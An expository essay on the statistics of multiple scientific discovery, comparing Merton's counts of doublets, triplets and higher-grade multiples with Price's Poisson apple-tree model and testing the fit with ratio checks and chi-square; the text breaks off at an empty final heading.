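# Chance models of multiple discovery and the Poisson fit to multiplicity counts

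## What multiple discovery is and why its counts matter

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or teams independently find the same thing. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus in the seventeenth century, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection in the nineteenth. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, uses both cases to introduce an old disagreement about whether new ideas come mainly from the creativity of particular individuals or groups, or are "in the air", so that anyone with the right background knowledge could pick them up.

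Scholars have collected such cases for more than a century. In their collections, cases with two discoverers are plentiful, cases with three are much rarer, and cases with six or more are very rare. In the 1960s and 1970s a few researchers began to ask whether they could infer from the steepness of that decline why multiple discovery happens. Perhaps a discovery becomes almost certain once enough knowledge has accumulated. Or perhaps many people search more or less at random, and occasionally two or three of them find the same thing. The answer matters because science would have missed little that was within reach if discoveries are nearly certain, but a great deal if they are lucky hits.

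### Terms

The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, shortened "independent multiple discoveries" to "multiples", a term still in use. A **multiple** is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently. A **singleton** is a discovery that only one person or team makes. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton added the **nullton**, a possible discovery that nobody makes in the period under study. The **grade** of a multiple is the number of its independent discoverers. A doublet, such as calculus, has grade two, and a triplet has grade three.

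It is hard to show that two discoveries were independent. People sometimes mistake a half-remembered idea for a new one, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. Merton gives an example from the statistician W. Allen Wallis, who published a textbook with Harry Roberts in 1956 that numbered each table by the page it appeared on. An economist wrote to tell them that a 1932 statistics handbook had used the same system. Wallis replied that he almost certainly had a copy of the handbook in his office and could not recall ever looking into it, but that he might have seen the numbering there and forgotten, so nobody can now tell whether the case was a doublet.

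Two people who make the same discovery usually do not produce identical work. Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both recast Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof. Church used a notation called the lambda calculus, and Turing used an imaginary computing machine. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) treat this work as one discovery made twice, because they consider independent papers functionally equivalent if they build on the same idea to address similar problems. Under a stricter definition, the two could count as singletons, or discoveries made only once.

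Merton's definition covers discoveries that are simultaneous or nearly so, but it also covers rediscoveries, in which someone unknowingly finds what another person found years earlier. Drawing on Merton's work, the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, left many results that remained unknown until others discovered them again. Any count of multiples therefore depends on a **window**, the time after a first success during which a second still counts as independent and simultaneous. With a window of a few years, some of Merton's doublets would become singletons.

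### How the lists were made

Merton dates the sociological interest in multiples from 1917, when the anthropologist Alfred L. Kroeber published "The Superorganic", an influential paper partly on the subject. Five years later the sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) argued that an invention is inevitable if its preconditions are in place, although nobody can know it in advance, and that it does not depend on any single inventor.

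Many people had already proposed that discoveries come in multiples, and Merton enjoyed that this hypothesis was itself a multiple. His partial list of people who had noticed multiples and drawn the same conclusion includes Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels, Francis Galton and Albert Einstein, and he traced its main ingredients back some 350 years to Francis Bacon. But it bothered him that the idea had not advanced. Forty years after Ogburn and Thomas, writers were still noting the same fact and adding a few examples of their own.

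His remedy was to study cases one by one. With his colleague Elinor Barber he chose 264 multiples, from what he called a multitude, for intensive examination; Li and colleagues give the span of the list as 1600 to 1950. It is a selection, then, and not a census. One early result concerned quarrels over who came first. Of the 36 multiples before 1700, 92 percent had led to a strenuous priority dispute. The share was 72 percent in the eighteenth century, 74 percent in the first half of the nineteenth and 59 percent in the second half, and it fell to 33 percent in the first half of the twentieth. Merton suggested that scientists may have grown more aware that, with so many investigators in each field, somebody else was likely to make the same find. (Disputes also leave letters and pamphlets behind, which may make the disputed cases easier for a historian to find.)

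Simonton went on to build larger collections. In a 1979 paper he analysed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. His later list reached 1,434 multiples from 1350 to 1990 and, according to Li and colleagues, took a decade of manual searching. Part of this work is now automated. Li and colleagues also use 880 multiples from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures, where discoveries count as the same if their protein similarity score is above 50 percent. For the older lists, scholars judged whether discoveries were the same by reading the record.

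Merton's list of 264 cases is small by comparison, but much of the argument about chance has depended on how those cases divide by grade. The breakdown comes from his 1961 paper, *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*.

| Grade | Name | Number in Merton's list | Share of the 264 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nulltons | not recorded | – |
| 1 | Singletons | not recorded | – |
| 2 | Doublets | 179 | 67.8% |
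| 3 | Triplets | 51 | 19.3% |
| 4 | Quadruplets | 17 | 6.4% |
| 5 | Quintuplets | 6 | 2.3% |
| 6 | Sextuplets | 8 | 3.0% |
| 7 | Septuplets | 1 | 0.4% |
| 8 | Octuplets | 0 | 0% |
| 9 | Ninefold cases | 2 | 0.8% |

Two thirds of the cases are doublets. There are about three and a half times as many doublets as triplets, and three times as many triplets as quadruplets. After that the decline is irregular, with more sextuplets than quintuplets and two cases of nine discoverers each. Only 17 multiples have a grade of five or more, so a historian who moved two or three of them to another row would visibly change the bottom of the table. The same change would matter much less at the top. The list contains 682 independent acts of discovery, an average of 2.6 per multiple.

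### Zeitgeist, genius and chance

Three explanations have competed to account for such figures. (A fourth, that discovery follows a logic which any trained person can apply, belongs more to philosophers and cognitive psychologists.)

The zeitgeist explanation is named after the German for "spirit of the times". In *Creativity in Science*, Simonton quotes Merton's version, in which discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary kinds of knowledge have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. They may do so because society needs an answer or because the question arises within the science. Multiples would be expected under these conditions, since people who share the same knowledge and problem tend to reach the same result.

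Merton reversed the usual view that singletons are normal and multiples are the curiosity. His 1961 paper, as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, calls singletons the "residual cases" that need special explanation and holds that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) objects that the special explanation Merton had in mind was always going to be sociological, and that a historian of mathematics may still learn something from individual theorems and the clever people who found them. Views like Merton's, in which a discovery is nearly certain once it is ripe, form the **inevitability reading** of the counts.

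Merton was less of a determinist than he can seem. He wrote that discovery is inevitable only under conditions that nobody had yet properly identified. The record of a multiple names the scientists who succeeded but usually omits how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists, and of what competence, must work on a problem before a solution within a given time becomes likely. If the number falls far enough, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

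Suppose that ten people work on a problem and that each has a 20 percent chance of solving it within five years, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If only two people work on the same problem, with the same state of knowledge, the chance is 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent.

Funding bodies in Merton's day wanted to eliminate "wasteful duplication", but he thought that allowing only one grant per problem could lower the chance of solving it at all, particularly for basic, non-routine problems. He also thought that later discoverers could be useful, because a published finding can go unnoticed and a second or third announcement raises the chance that other scientists take it up. He wanted to calculate the best amount of redundancy, with enough independent efforts to make success about as likely as it can be, but not so many that the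 last few add almost nothing. He admitted that he had barely formulated this problem and had not solved it.

The genius explanation attributes discoveries to great scientists with "abilities, personalities and backgrounds that set them apart from their colleagues", in Simonton's 1979 description (quoted in *What's in a name?*). This view easily accounts for singletons but has trouble with ordinary multiples, because if a discovery needed a Newton, it is odd that a Leibniz was also available to make it. Merton, however, fitted genius into his own theory by treating one great scientist as the equivalent of many lesser ones. The genius view works best for discoveries that come decades too early. *What's in a name?* points out that accumulated knowledge does not explain those well: if the time was ripe for the second discoverer, it can hardly have been ripe for the first.

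The chance explanation, the least flattering to scientists, holds that ideas arrive more by happy accident than by design. Simonton traces it back through an 1896 essay by the physicist Ernst Mach and a 1940 article by the physiologist Walter Cannon. The usual example is Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin. Simonton thinks chance and genius can be compatible, because some scientists seem to be lucky repeatedly, which suggests that part of genius is a talent for exploiting accidents. But he regards chance and zeitgeist as strikingly incompatible, since it is hard to see how a pure accident could also be the inevitable product of its society.

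A statistical model can treat discoveries as random even when they aren't accidents like Fleming's. Two rival chemists may each test compounds in a strict and sensible order, but not the same order. If nobody can tell beforehand which of them will reach the useful compound, or whether either will before the money runs out, their success is effectively random for the purpose of counting discoverers. The **chance reading** of the counts requires only this unpredictability and a large number of people trying. It implies that many possible discoveries go unmade simply by chance.

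### From grades to explanations

The existence of multiples cannot settle the matter. Crowded fields will produce some doublets under either explanation, and even a believer in genius can accept that two geniuses sometimes live at the same time. Researchers hoped the explanations would imply different proportions of triplets to doublets, quadruplets to triplets, and so on.

An informal experiment by Herbert Simon, the psychologist who won a Nobel Prize in economics, illustrates one extreme. According to Simonton, Simon described some data to eight colleagues who were good at applied mathematics, each at a separate lunch. An exponential function fitted the data for large values and a straight line fitted them for small values, and Simon asked each colleague to suggest one smooth function for the whole range. Five of the eight came up within minutes with the formula for black-body radiation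 that had earned Max Planck a Nobel Prize.

The experiment is weaker evidence about real discovery than it looks, because Simon had already picked out the problem and stated it in the helpful form, and a good applied mathematician may well have met the formula before. But if ten people worked on every problem in science, each with the same five-in-eight chance of success, the typical discovery would have about six independent discoverers and fewer than one in a hundred would be a doublet, which is very different from the pattern in Merton's list.

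At the other extreme, a great many people try and each has only a tiny chance of success. One success is then already fairly lucky, and each further success is another coincidence, so the counts should fall quickly as the grade rises. The Poisson distribution gives the exact proportions. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested this model for multiples, and Simonton compared it in a 1978 paper with the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded, according to his summary in *Abstracts 1-199*, that the progress of science and technology is "to a large measure indeterminate". He thought the results were equally strong evidence against social determinism and against the theory of great geniuses.

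In the 1979 paper, Simonton used four tests to compare the distribution of grades overall and within single disciplines, and to examine how a scientist's eminence was related to taking part in multiples and to winning priority. He reports that the chance theory performed best, with zeitgeist second. He then tried to combine the main features of all three theories in a single probabilistic account.

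A steep fall in the counts is still compatible with the inevitability reading. Some problems may have only a handful of people working on them, which caps the grade, and news of a first success may persuade everyone else to stop. In either case, a discovery that was almost bound to happen could enter the list as a doublet or not at all. The two extremes above show why people thought the grades could be informative, but a defender of inevitability does not have to hold that every competent person who tries will succeed.

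The first two rows of the table present a more awkward difficulty. A list of multiples leaves out singletons by design, and no archive records the discoveries that nobody made. Statisticians call such figures **truncated counts**, because the low end of the distribution is missing. The two readings disagree most about this low end. The inevitability reading implies that there should be very few nulltons among the discoveries that were ripe and that enough people were pursuing, whereas the chance reading predicts many nulltons and probably plenty of singletons too. Merton's 179 doublets are compatible with a hundred singletons or with several thousand. To estimate the missing grades, a researcher has to assume a mathematical form for the whole distribution, fit it to the doublets and higher grades, and calculate what it implies for grades one and zero.

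## How random search produces a Poisson distribution

The usual choice of a Poisson distribution for multiplicity counts comes from a thought experiment about an apple tree. In *Little Science, Big Science*, Price (1963) imagined 1,000 people who each pick one apple at random from a tree that holds 1,000. The apples stand for possible discoveries and the people for researchers. Nobody can see which apple anyone else is reaching for, so two or three people sometimes pick the same one.

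When there are as many people as apples, only a little over a third of the apples end up with exactly one picker, and about as many stay on the tree.

### From one apple to a formula

Each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a given apple and a 999 in 1,000 chance of missing it. The apple stays on the tree only if all 1,000 people miss it, which has probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.3677.

For the apple to have exactly one picker, one person must choose it while the other 999 miss. Any of the 1,000 people could be the one, so the probability is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or 0.3681. For exactly two pickers, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible pairs, and the probability is 499,500 × 0.001² × 0.999⁹⁹⁸, or 0.1840.

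The same reasoning works for any number of people n, each with a chance p of picking the apple. The probability of exactly k pickers is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Statisticians call this the binomial distribution. Its first factor counts the groups of k people who could be the pickers, its second is the chance that everyone in the group picks the apple, and its third is the chance that everyone else misses.

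The binomial formula is exact, but a historian who wants to use it needs both n and p, and usually knows neither. Fortunately, when n is large and p is small, only their product matters. Call the product λ, so that p = λ/n, and rearrange the formula:

P(k) = (λ^k / k!) × [n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) / n^k] × (1 − λ/n)^n × (1 − λ/n)^(−k)

Now let n grow while λ and k stay fixed. The square bracket approaches 1 (for two pickers out of 1,000 people it is already 0.999). The last factor also approaches 1, because λ/n shrinks towards zero. The remaining factor, (1 − λ/n)^n, approaches e^(−λ), where e is the constant 2.718…. This leaves the Poisson distribution:

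P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

In the apple example, λ is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The Poisson formula gives a probability of 0.3679 that an apple is untouched, compared with the exact value of 0.3677. Over the whole tree, this changes the expected number of untouched apples by about a fifth of an apple.

| Pickers | Equivalent in science | Expected number of apples | People holding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nulltons | 368 | 0 |
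| 1 | Singletons | 368 | 368 |
| 2 | Doublets | 184 | 368 |
| 3 | Triplets | 61 | 184 |
| 4 | Quadruplets | 15 | 61 |
| 5 | Quintuplets | 3 | 15 |
| 6 or more | Sextuplets and above | fewer than 1 | 4 |

These numbers are averages. If the 1,000 people repeated the exercise many times, the number of untouched apples would usually be within about 20 of the average, 368.

The decline becomes proportionally steeper at each step because P(k + 1) divided by P(k) is λ/(k + 1). With λ = 1, there are half as many doublets as singletons, a third as many triplets as doublets, and a quarter as many quadruplets as triplets.

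The last column of the table shows why scientists may find collisions more common than historians do. Of the 632 apples picked, 264 (42 percent) have more than one picker. But 632 of the 1,000 people (63 percent) share an apple, because each shared apple has at least two pickers.

### What Price concluded

The Victorian polymath Francis Galton argued in *English Men of Science* that simultaneous discoverers must draw on "a common but hidden source", since "no mere chance would account for simultaneous discovery". The apple tree is a counterexample, because its pickers have no common source and still produce 264 multiples.

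Price expected 184 doublets and 61 triplets, not far from the 179 and 51 that Merton counted. He took the resemblance as a sign that many researchers search more or less at random and occasionally make the same discovery. His argument should not be read as precise. In their foreword to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the 1986 edition of the book, Merton and Eugene Garfield cite a colleague's remark that Price took data seriously, "but not too seriously". They add that he liked to speak of "laws" where others would have said "hypotheses".

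The model's total of 264 multiples equals the number on Merton's list, but this match is no evidence for the model, because the total depends on how many apples the tree holds, and nobody knows how many discoveries there were to be made. A tree of about 56,000 apples with a λ of 0.1 would also yield 264 multiples, as would a tree of 275 apples with a λ of 5. The three trees differ in how the 264 divide by grade, with about 255 doublets when λ is 0.1, 184 when it is 1 and 23 when it is 5, so any information about λ has to come from the grades.

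### What λ measures

λ is the number of searchers multiplied by each searcher's chance of making a particular discovery. It is therefore the average number of independent discoverers per possible discovery, with the discoveries that nobody makes included in the average. It equals 1 in Price's example only because he put as many people as apples into it. He did not estimate it from the history of science.

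Many combinations of group size and individual chance give the same λ. A thousand people with one chance in 1,000 each and 10,000 people with one chance in 10,000 each produce practically the same table, so we could not work out how many people had been searching even from a perfect record of the grades. The Poisson approximation also works fairly well for small groups. Ten people with one chance in ten each would leave 349 of 1,000 discoveries unmade, fairly close to the Poisson figure of 368. The approximation fails when a few people each have a good chance. Two people with one chance in two each also have a λ of 1, but they can never produce a triplet.

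The Poisson approximation still holds if some people at Price's tree pick no apple, just as some researchers make no discovery. If half the people picked nothing, each person's chance of picking a particular apple would fall to one in 2,000, and λ would be 0.5.

Changing the number of people at the tree changes the outcome completely, although everyone still picks at random.

| λ | People | Apples nobody picks | Apples with one picker | Apples with two or more | Multiples as a share of apples picked |
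|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 905 | 90 | 5 | 5% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 368 | 368 | 264 | 42% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 7 | 34 | 960 | 97% |

(Rounding makes the last row add up to 1,001.) At λ = 0.1 the searchers miss nine tenths of the apples, and multiples are rare. At λ = 5 they miss seven apples in 1,000, and the most common outcomes are four and five pickers per apple. Each searcher at the third tree has at most a tiny chance of picking any given apple, but someone is almost certain to pick it. The probability that at least one person makes a discovery is 1 − e^(−λ), which passes 99 percent when λ reaches about 4.6.

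So a discovery can be nearly inevitable even if search is random. Merton could accept the whole derivation and say that λ is large for a ripe discovery. The chance reading needs the further claim that λ is small enough for many discoveries to go unmade.

The recorded share of multiples is very low in at least one modern field, structural biology. Clancy describes a study by Hill and Stein of the Protein Data Bank, which is close to a census of ideas in the field because almost all protein models end up there. Hill and Stein found that 2.9 percent of proteins involved multiple independent discovery. Under a Poisson distribution with a single rate, that share would correspond to a λ of about 0.06.

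### Adding time

Price's pickers all reach for the tree at once, but researchers may work on a problem for decades. λ therefore also depends on how long they keep trying and on how long after the first success others can still make the discovery independently.

The computer scientist Richard Lipton (2011), in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*, presents a model that includes time, suggested by his co-author Ken Regan. They wanted to explain how a mathematical problem can stay open for decades and then receive two independent solutions at nearly the same time. In the model, proofs of a theorem arrive randomly at a steady average rate, and one arrival does not affect the next. A second proof counts as independent if it arrives before news of the first has spread.

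Suppose other researchers would produce half a proof per decade on average, and news takes three months to spread. The expected number of further proofs in those three months is 0.5 × 0.25/10 = 0.0125. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.0125), or about 1.24 percent.

For a rougher estimate, Lipton and Regan allowed a window of a whole year and looked at how long five famous problems had gone unsolved. The times ranged from about 6 years, for the discovery of NP-completeness in computer science, to 53 years, for Bartel van der Waerden's conjecture about matrices. They rounded the average to 25 years, which implies that about one prominent theorem in 25, or 4 percent, should have independent co-discoverers.

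Lipton was still puzzled, because coincidences in the fields he knew best seemed more common than the model predicted. The prediction may even be slightly too high, because all five problems were doublets. If some theorems are easier than others, doublets should be most common among those proved quickly. A typical theorem would then remain unproved for more than 25 years, and the model would predict even fewer coincidences.

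### What the model assumes

The textbook chapter *Discrete Random Variables* emphasizes the physical assumptions behind distributions such as the binomial and the Poisson. The apple tree model makes three assumptions that are all doubtful for research: every apple is equally easy to reach, the pickers choose independently, and nobody avoids an apple because someone else has reached it first.

Equal chances would mean that every possible discovery is equally hard and attracts equal effort. Lipton and Regan assume this for theorems, reasoning that a coincidence on an easy theorem is less notable anyway. Merton takes nearly the opposite position, that multiples occur when many investigators focus on the same problem. If some discoveries are easier than others, more of them are never made, and more are made by many people, than a Poisson distribution with the same average predicts. Li and colleagues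 report a long tail of high grades in all four collections they examined.

The researchers do not have to be equally good. If one is ten times as likely as each of the others to make any given discovery, that researcher adds ten times as much to λ, and the Poisson formula still holds approximately as long as no one's chance of making it is large. This fits Merton's idea that one great scientist is equivalent to many lesser ones.

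Lipton and Regan's version also requires that a theorem does not become easier to prove over time. Several readers objected. One pointed out that the *Entscheidungsproblem*, the question about mechanical proof that Church and Turing settled, dates from 1928 but could not have been solved before Gödel's work of 1931. The mathematician Tim Gowers gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture, which one person eventually proved, but only after Richard Hamilton's work had made it a substantially different problem.

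The objection is right about the history, but it affects the distribution of grades less than it might seem to. If the chance of success rises over the years in the same way for every discovery, the total number of discoverers still follows a Poisson distribution, and λ is the chance added up over the whole period. But successes bunch together in time after the problem becomes tractable, which might account for some of the coincidences that puzzled Lipton.

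Independence is harder to judge because the word has two meanings here. Historians call two discoveries independent if neither discoverer knew of the other's work. The Poisson model uses a stricter definition, in which knowing that one person has solved a problem must not change our estimate of the chance that another person will solve it. Researchers who read the same journals can easily be independent in the first sense but not the second.

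The HOMFLY polynomial, a formula that helps mathematicians tell knots apart, illustrates the difference. In late September and early October 1984, a journal received announcements of the same result from four groups within a few days. The editors were satisfied that the groups had worked completely independently, and all agreed to publish a joint paper. But recent work by the mathematician Vaughan Jones had inspired all four. A reader who told Lipton about the case thought that somebody could easily have found the polynomial in the 1960s. Nobody did, and then four groups found it almost at once, which is hard to reconcile with a chance of finding it that had stayed low and constant for twenty years. It would be less surprising if Jones's work had suddenly raised λ for this discovery and the four groups had then searched separately.

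The last assumption, that nobody stops, holds at the tree because everyone reaches at the same instant. In research, people may stop once they hear that someone else has succeeded. Lipton and Regan deal with this by letting the search run undisturbed until the window closes and counting nothing afterwards. That would be accurate if everyone heard the news on the same day, but some people hear of a result from a colleague within hours and others read about it a year later. News can also help the people who keep going. Lipton says he could understand a second proof if the second researcher had learned only that the problem was solved, since knowing that a solution exists is a good reason to persist. In either case, the first success changes the chance of a second, and the counts may no longer follow a Poisson distribution.

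## How well the Poisson distribution fits the recorded counts

Price's tree and Merton's list both contain 264 multiples, which makes them easy to compare row by row.

| Grade | Merton's list | Price's tree (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The top three rows agree quite well. Even if λ were exactly 1, chance alone would typically shift the numbers of doublets and triplets by about seven each from one set of 264 multiples to the next, so gaps of 5 and 10 are unremarkable. The bottom row agrees poorly. Fewer than half of such trees would have even one apple with six or more pickers, but Merton found eleven discoveries with that many discoverers. Price would have needed about 18 trees to expect eleven such apples.

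In his 1978 paper, Simonton reported that the Poisson distribution "can predict almost all of the observed variation" in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. He also inferred that historians may have greatly underestimated the number of multiples, particularly those with few discoverers.

A model can predict almost all of the variation and still be wrong about something important. Merton's list of counts is short enough to check by hand.

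### A check that does not need the missing grades

Under a Poisson distribution, the expected number of discoveries made k + 1 times is λ/(k + 1) times the number made k times. Multiplying the ratio of the two counts by k + 1 therefore gives λ for every k. The number of possible discoveries cancels out of the ratio, so this check doesn't need counts of singletons or nulltons.

| Grades compared | Calculation | Implied λ | Rough 95% range |
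|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 3 × 51 / 179 | 0.85 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 × 17 / 51 | 1.33 | 0.8 to 2.3 |
| 4 and 5 | 5 × 6 / 17 | 1.76 | 0.7 to 4.5 |
| 5 and 6 | 6 × 8 / 6 | 8.0 | 2.8 to 23 |

The implied λ should stay level, apart from chance scatter, but it rises at every step. The ranges in the last column allow for that scatter. A λ of about 1 is compatible with the first three rows, although the estimates creep upwards. It is not compatible with the fourth, whose range does not even overlap with the range in the first row. (Beyond grade six the counts are too small to be useful: the next ratio gives 0.88, the one after it gives zero, and the last requires a division by zero.)

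The estimate of 8.0 comes from only 14 multiples, so a few mistakes could have inflated it. If four of the eight sextuplets were really quintuplets that historians had credited with one discoverer too many, correcting them would lower the last estimate from 8.0 to 2.4 and raise the one before it from 1.76 to 2.9. Both would still be well above the 0.85 from doublets and triplets.

### Fitting a truncated Poisson distribution

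The ratio check uses two grades at a time. A stricter test fits a single λ to the whole list and then measures how far the counts depart from the Poisson prediction.

Because the list leaves out grades zero and one, the ordinary Poisson probabilities are too small. They have to add up to 1 over the grades that Merton could record, so we divide each of them by the probability of two or more discoverers:

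P(k, given k ≥ 2) = (e^(−λ) λ^k / k!) / (1 − e^(−λ) − λe^(−λ))

The average grade under this truncated distribution is

λ(1 − e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ) − λe^(−λ))

The standard method, maximum likelihood, selects the λ that makes the observed list most probable. For this distribution, that is the λ at which the predicted average equals the observed average, 682/264, or 2.583. Price's λ of 1 gives only 2.39. A λ of 1.398 matches the observed average, and rounding it to 1.4 gives 2.584.

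With that λ, a list of 264 multiples should contain about 156 doublets, 73 triplets, 25 quadruplets, 7 quintuplets and 2 cases of higher grade. Merton recorded 179, 51, 17, 6 and 11, respectively.

A chi-square test measures how far the observed counts differ from the expected counts. For each row, it squares the difference between the two and divides by the expected count. The test becomes unreliable when an expected count is very small. Statisticians usually want an expected count of at least five in each row, so the table combines grades five and above into one row.

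| Grade | Observed | Expected | Difference | Contribution to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 156.4 | +22.6 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 51 | 72.9 | −21.9 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 17 | 25.5 | −8.5 | 2.8 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 9.2 | +7.8 | 6.6 |
| Total | 264 | 264 | 0 | 19.3 |

The table has four rows, but the expected counts must add up to 264 and we used the data to choose λ, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If the multiples came from one Poisson distribution, the chi-squared total would exceed 5.99 in only 5 percent of samples. A total of 19.3 or more would turn up in about one sample in 15,000. No choice of λ brings the total below 19.

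Merging the last rows favored the model. On its own, the row for six or more discoverers would add 38.7 to the total, because it has 11 cases and the model predicts 2.1. Merging all the quadruplets and higher grades into one row favors the model even more, and the result then doesn't depend on whether a historian found four discoverers or nine. With λ refitted to the three remaining rows, the total is 6.8. The threshold for the one remaining degree of freedom is 3.84, so the Poisson distribution still fails, though less badly.

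Merton's list has more doublets, fewer triplets and quadruplets, and more cases with the highest numbers of discoverers than the fitted Poisson distribution predicts. Statisticians call this **overdispersion**, meaning that the number of discoverers varies more than a Poisson distribution with one rate allows. The grades on the list have a variance of 1.27, compared with 0.71 under the fitted model. The fitted λ of 1.4 is too high for the doublets and triplets and too low for the sextuplets, and no single value can fit both.

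### Why a model can explain 96 percent of the variance and fail

Simonton's claim holds for Merton's list if "almost all of the observed variation" refers to the share of variance explained. The fitted Poisson distribution accounts for about 96 percent of the variance in the counts over the eight grades from two to nine.

A model can easily explain most of the variance when one count is much larger than the rest. The eight grades average 33 multiples each. The doublets are 146 above that average, and because variance depends on squared distances, they alone account for 81 percent of the total. A model that predicts many doublets, some triplets and very little else will score well whatever mechanism it assumes. For example, a curve with no theory behind it, in which each grade has 37 percent as many cases as the grade below, explains about 99 percent of the variance.

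Price's original table makes the contrast clearer. It explains about 99 percent of the variance, more than the fitted distribution does, because its 184 doublets are closer to Merton's 179. But in a chi-square test with the same four rows, its total is about 51, far worse than the fitted distribution's 19.3. Price expected 0.5 sextuplets, and Merton listed eight. The squared error of 56 is only 0.2 percent of the total variation of about 26,000. Chi-square divides that 56 by the expected count of 0.5, so a separate row for sextuplets would add about 110 to the total.

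The chi-square result also depends on sample size. If Merton had collected a tenth as many multiples in the same proportions, the fitted model would explain the same share of the variance, but chi-square would be 1.9, too low to reject the Poisson distribution. Explained variance measures how closely the curve follows the counts, while chi-square tests whether chance could account for the remaining gaps, which is less plausible when gaps of the same proportion appear in a larger sample.

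Price and Simonton were right that random search produces counts that fall roughly as steeply with multiplicity as the recorded ones. But the recorded counts contain too many large multiples to fit a model in which every discovery has the same λ.

### Could the record be at fault?

Much of the misfit comes from the eleven multiples with six or more discoverers. They make up 4 percent of the cases and 11 percent of the individual acts of discovery. Without them, the best λ falls from 1.40 to 1.03, almost exactly Price's value, and the remaining 253 multiples fit the Poisson distribution acceptably. With quadruplets and quintuplets merged, chi-square is 2.2, below the threshold of 3.84.

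Dropping eleven cases changes λ by more than a third, so λ, and with it any estimate of the missing grades, depends heavily on a few judgements by historians. But dropping the cases that a model cannot explain is not a valid way to defend the model.

Those eleven cases may be overrepresented in Merton's list. A chi-square test assumes that the list is a random sample of all multiples, but Merton selected his cases from what he described as thousands. A scholar compiling examples is more likely to have heard of and remembered a discovery with seven claimants than one with two. The selection would have to be extreme, however. If λ were really 1.03, Merton would have had to include cases with six or more discoverers about 17 times as readily as doublets.

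Adding the low-grade multiples that Simonton suspects are missing from the record would not improve the fit either. The fitted model already predicts fewer doublets than Merton found. If historians overlooked another hundred doublets, the true ratio of triplets to doublets would be lower, and the λ implied by those two grades would fall below 0.85, further from the values at higher grades.

More generally, suppose that the chance of being recorded is proportional to the number of discoverers, so that a quadruplet is twice as likely as a doublet to reach the list. The ratio check would then give 1.5λ for doublets and triplets, 1.33λ for triplets and quadruplets, and 1.25λ for quadruplets and quintuplets, a falling series, whereas Merton's values rise. To produce a rising series from a single Poisson distribution, the chance of being recorded would have to grow by a larger factor with each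 additional discoverer. Fame may have that effect up to a point, but the assumption is awkward.

A better way to settle the question would be to look at other lists.

### Long tails in four collections

Li and colleagues plotted the grades of multiples in four collections and drew two curves through each, a Poisson distribution and a power law. Under the power law, the number of multiples of grade k is proportional to k^(−α) for some constant α. The curves differ most at high grades. A Poisson distribution falls by a larger proportion with each step up in grade, so very high grades practically never occur. The power law has a long tail because its proportional drop gets smaller with each step.

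| Collection | Multiples | Years | How the multiples were identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merton | 264 | 1600–1950 | Historical cases |
| Simonton | 1,434 | 1350–1990 | Historical cases |
| Protein Data Bank | 880 | 1999–2017 | Similarity of protein structures |
| Microsoft Academic Graph | 624 | 1900–2020 | Citations |

Li and colleagues report a long tail in all four and conclude that the evidence contradicts "Merton's Poisson model". That name is wrong, because Price proposed the model two years after Merton published his counts, and Simonton credited it to Price. The mistake affects their argument, which presents the result as a challenge to Merton's mathematics that leaves his sociology intact. Merton's belief that discoveries become inevitable never depended on a Poisson distribution. The model's failure is a bigger problem for Price and Simonton, who used it to argue for chance.

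The protein data should be a particularly hard case for the Poisson distribution, because multiples are so rare that λ would be only about 0.06. At that rate, about 862 of the 880 multiples would be doublets and 17 would be triplets, and the chance of even one quadruplet would be about one in four. Any visible tail beyond grade four would therefore be hard to explain with a single low rate.

### Does a power law fit better?

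Li and colleagues rely on the plotted curves. They report no goodness-of-fit test for the power law and no statistical comparison with the Poisson distribution or with long-tailed alternatives. Such tests matter because many distributions look alike on a graph when only a handful of cases are in the tail.

The same chi-square test can partly fill the gap for Merton's list. The best-fitting power law starting at grade two has an α of about 3.5 and, like the Poisson distribution, only one adjustable parameter.

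| Grade | Merton's list | Poisson (λ = 1.4) | Power law (α = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 156 | 186 |
| 3 | 51 | 73 | 44 |
| 4 | 17 | 25 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 2 | 11 |

With grades five and above merged, the power law has a chi-square of about 1.5, well below the rejection threshold of 5.99. The Poisson distribution has a chi-square of 19.3.

That supports a long tail more than it supports a power law in particular. The grades on Merton's list run only from two to nine, which is too narrow a range to distinguish a power law from similar distributions. The power law also predicts between two and three multiples with ten or more discoverers, but Merton's list has none. If the power law were correct, that would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. A distribution with a tail heavier than a Poisson distribution's but lighter than a power law's could fit just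 as well.

### Finding multiples through citations

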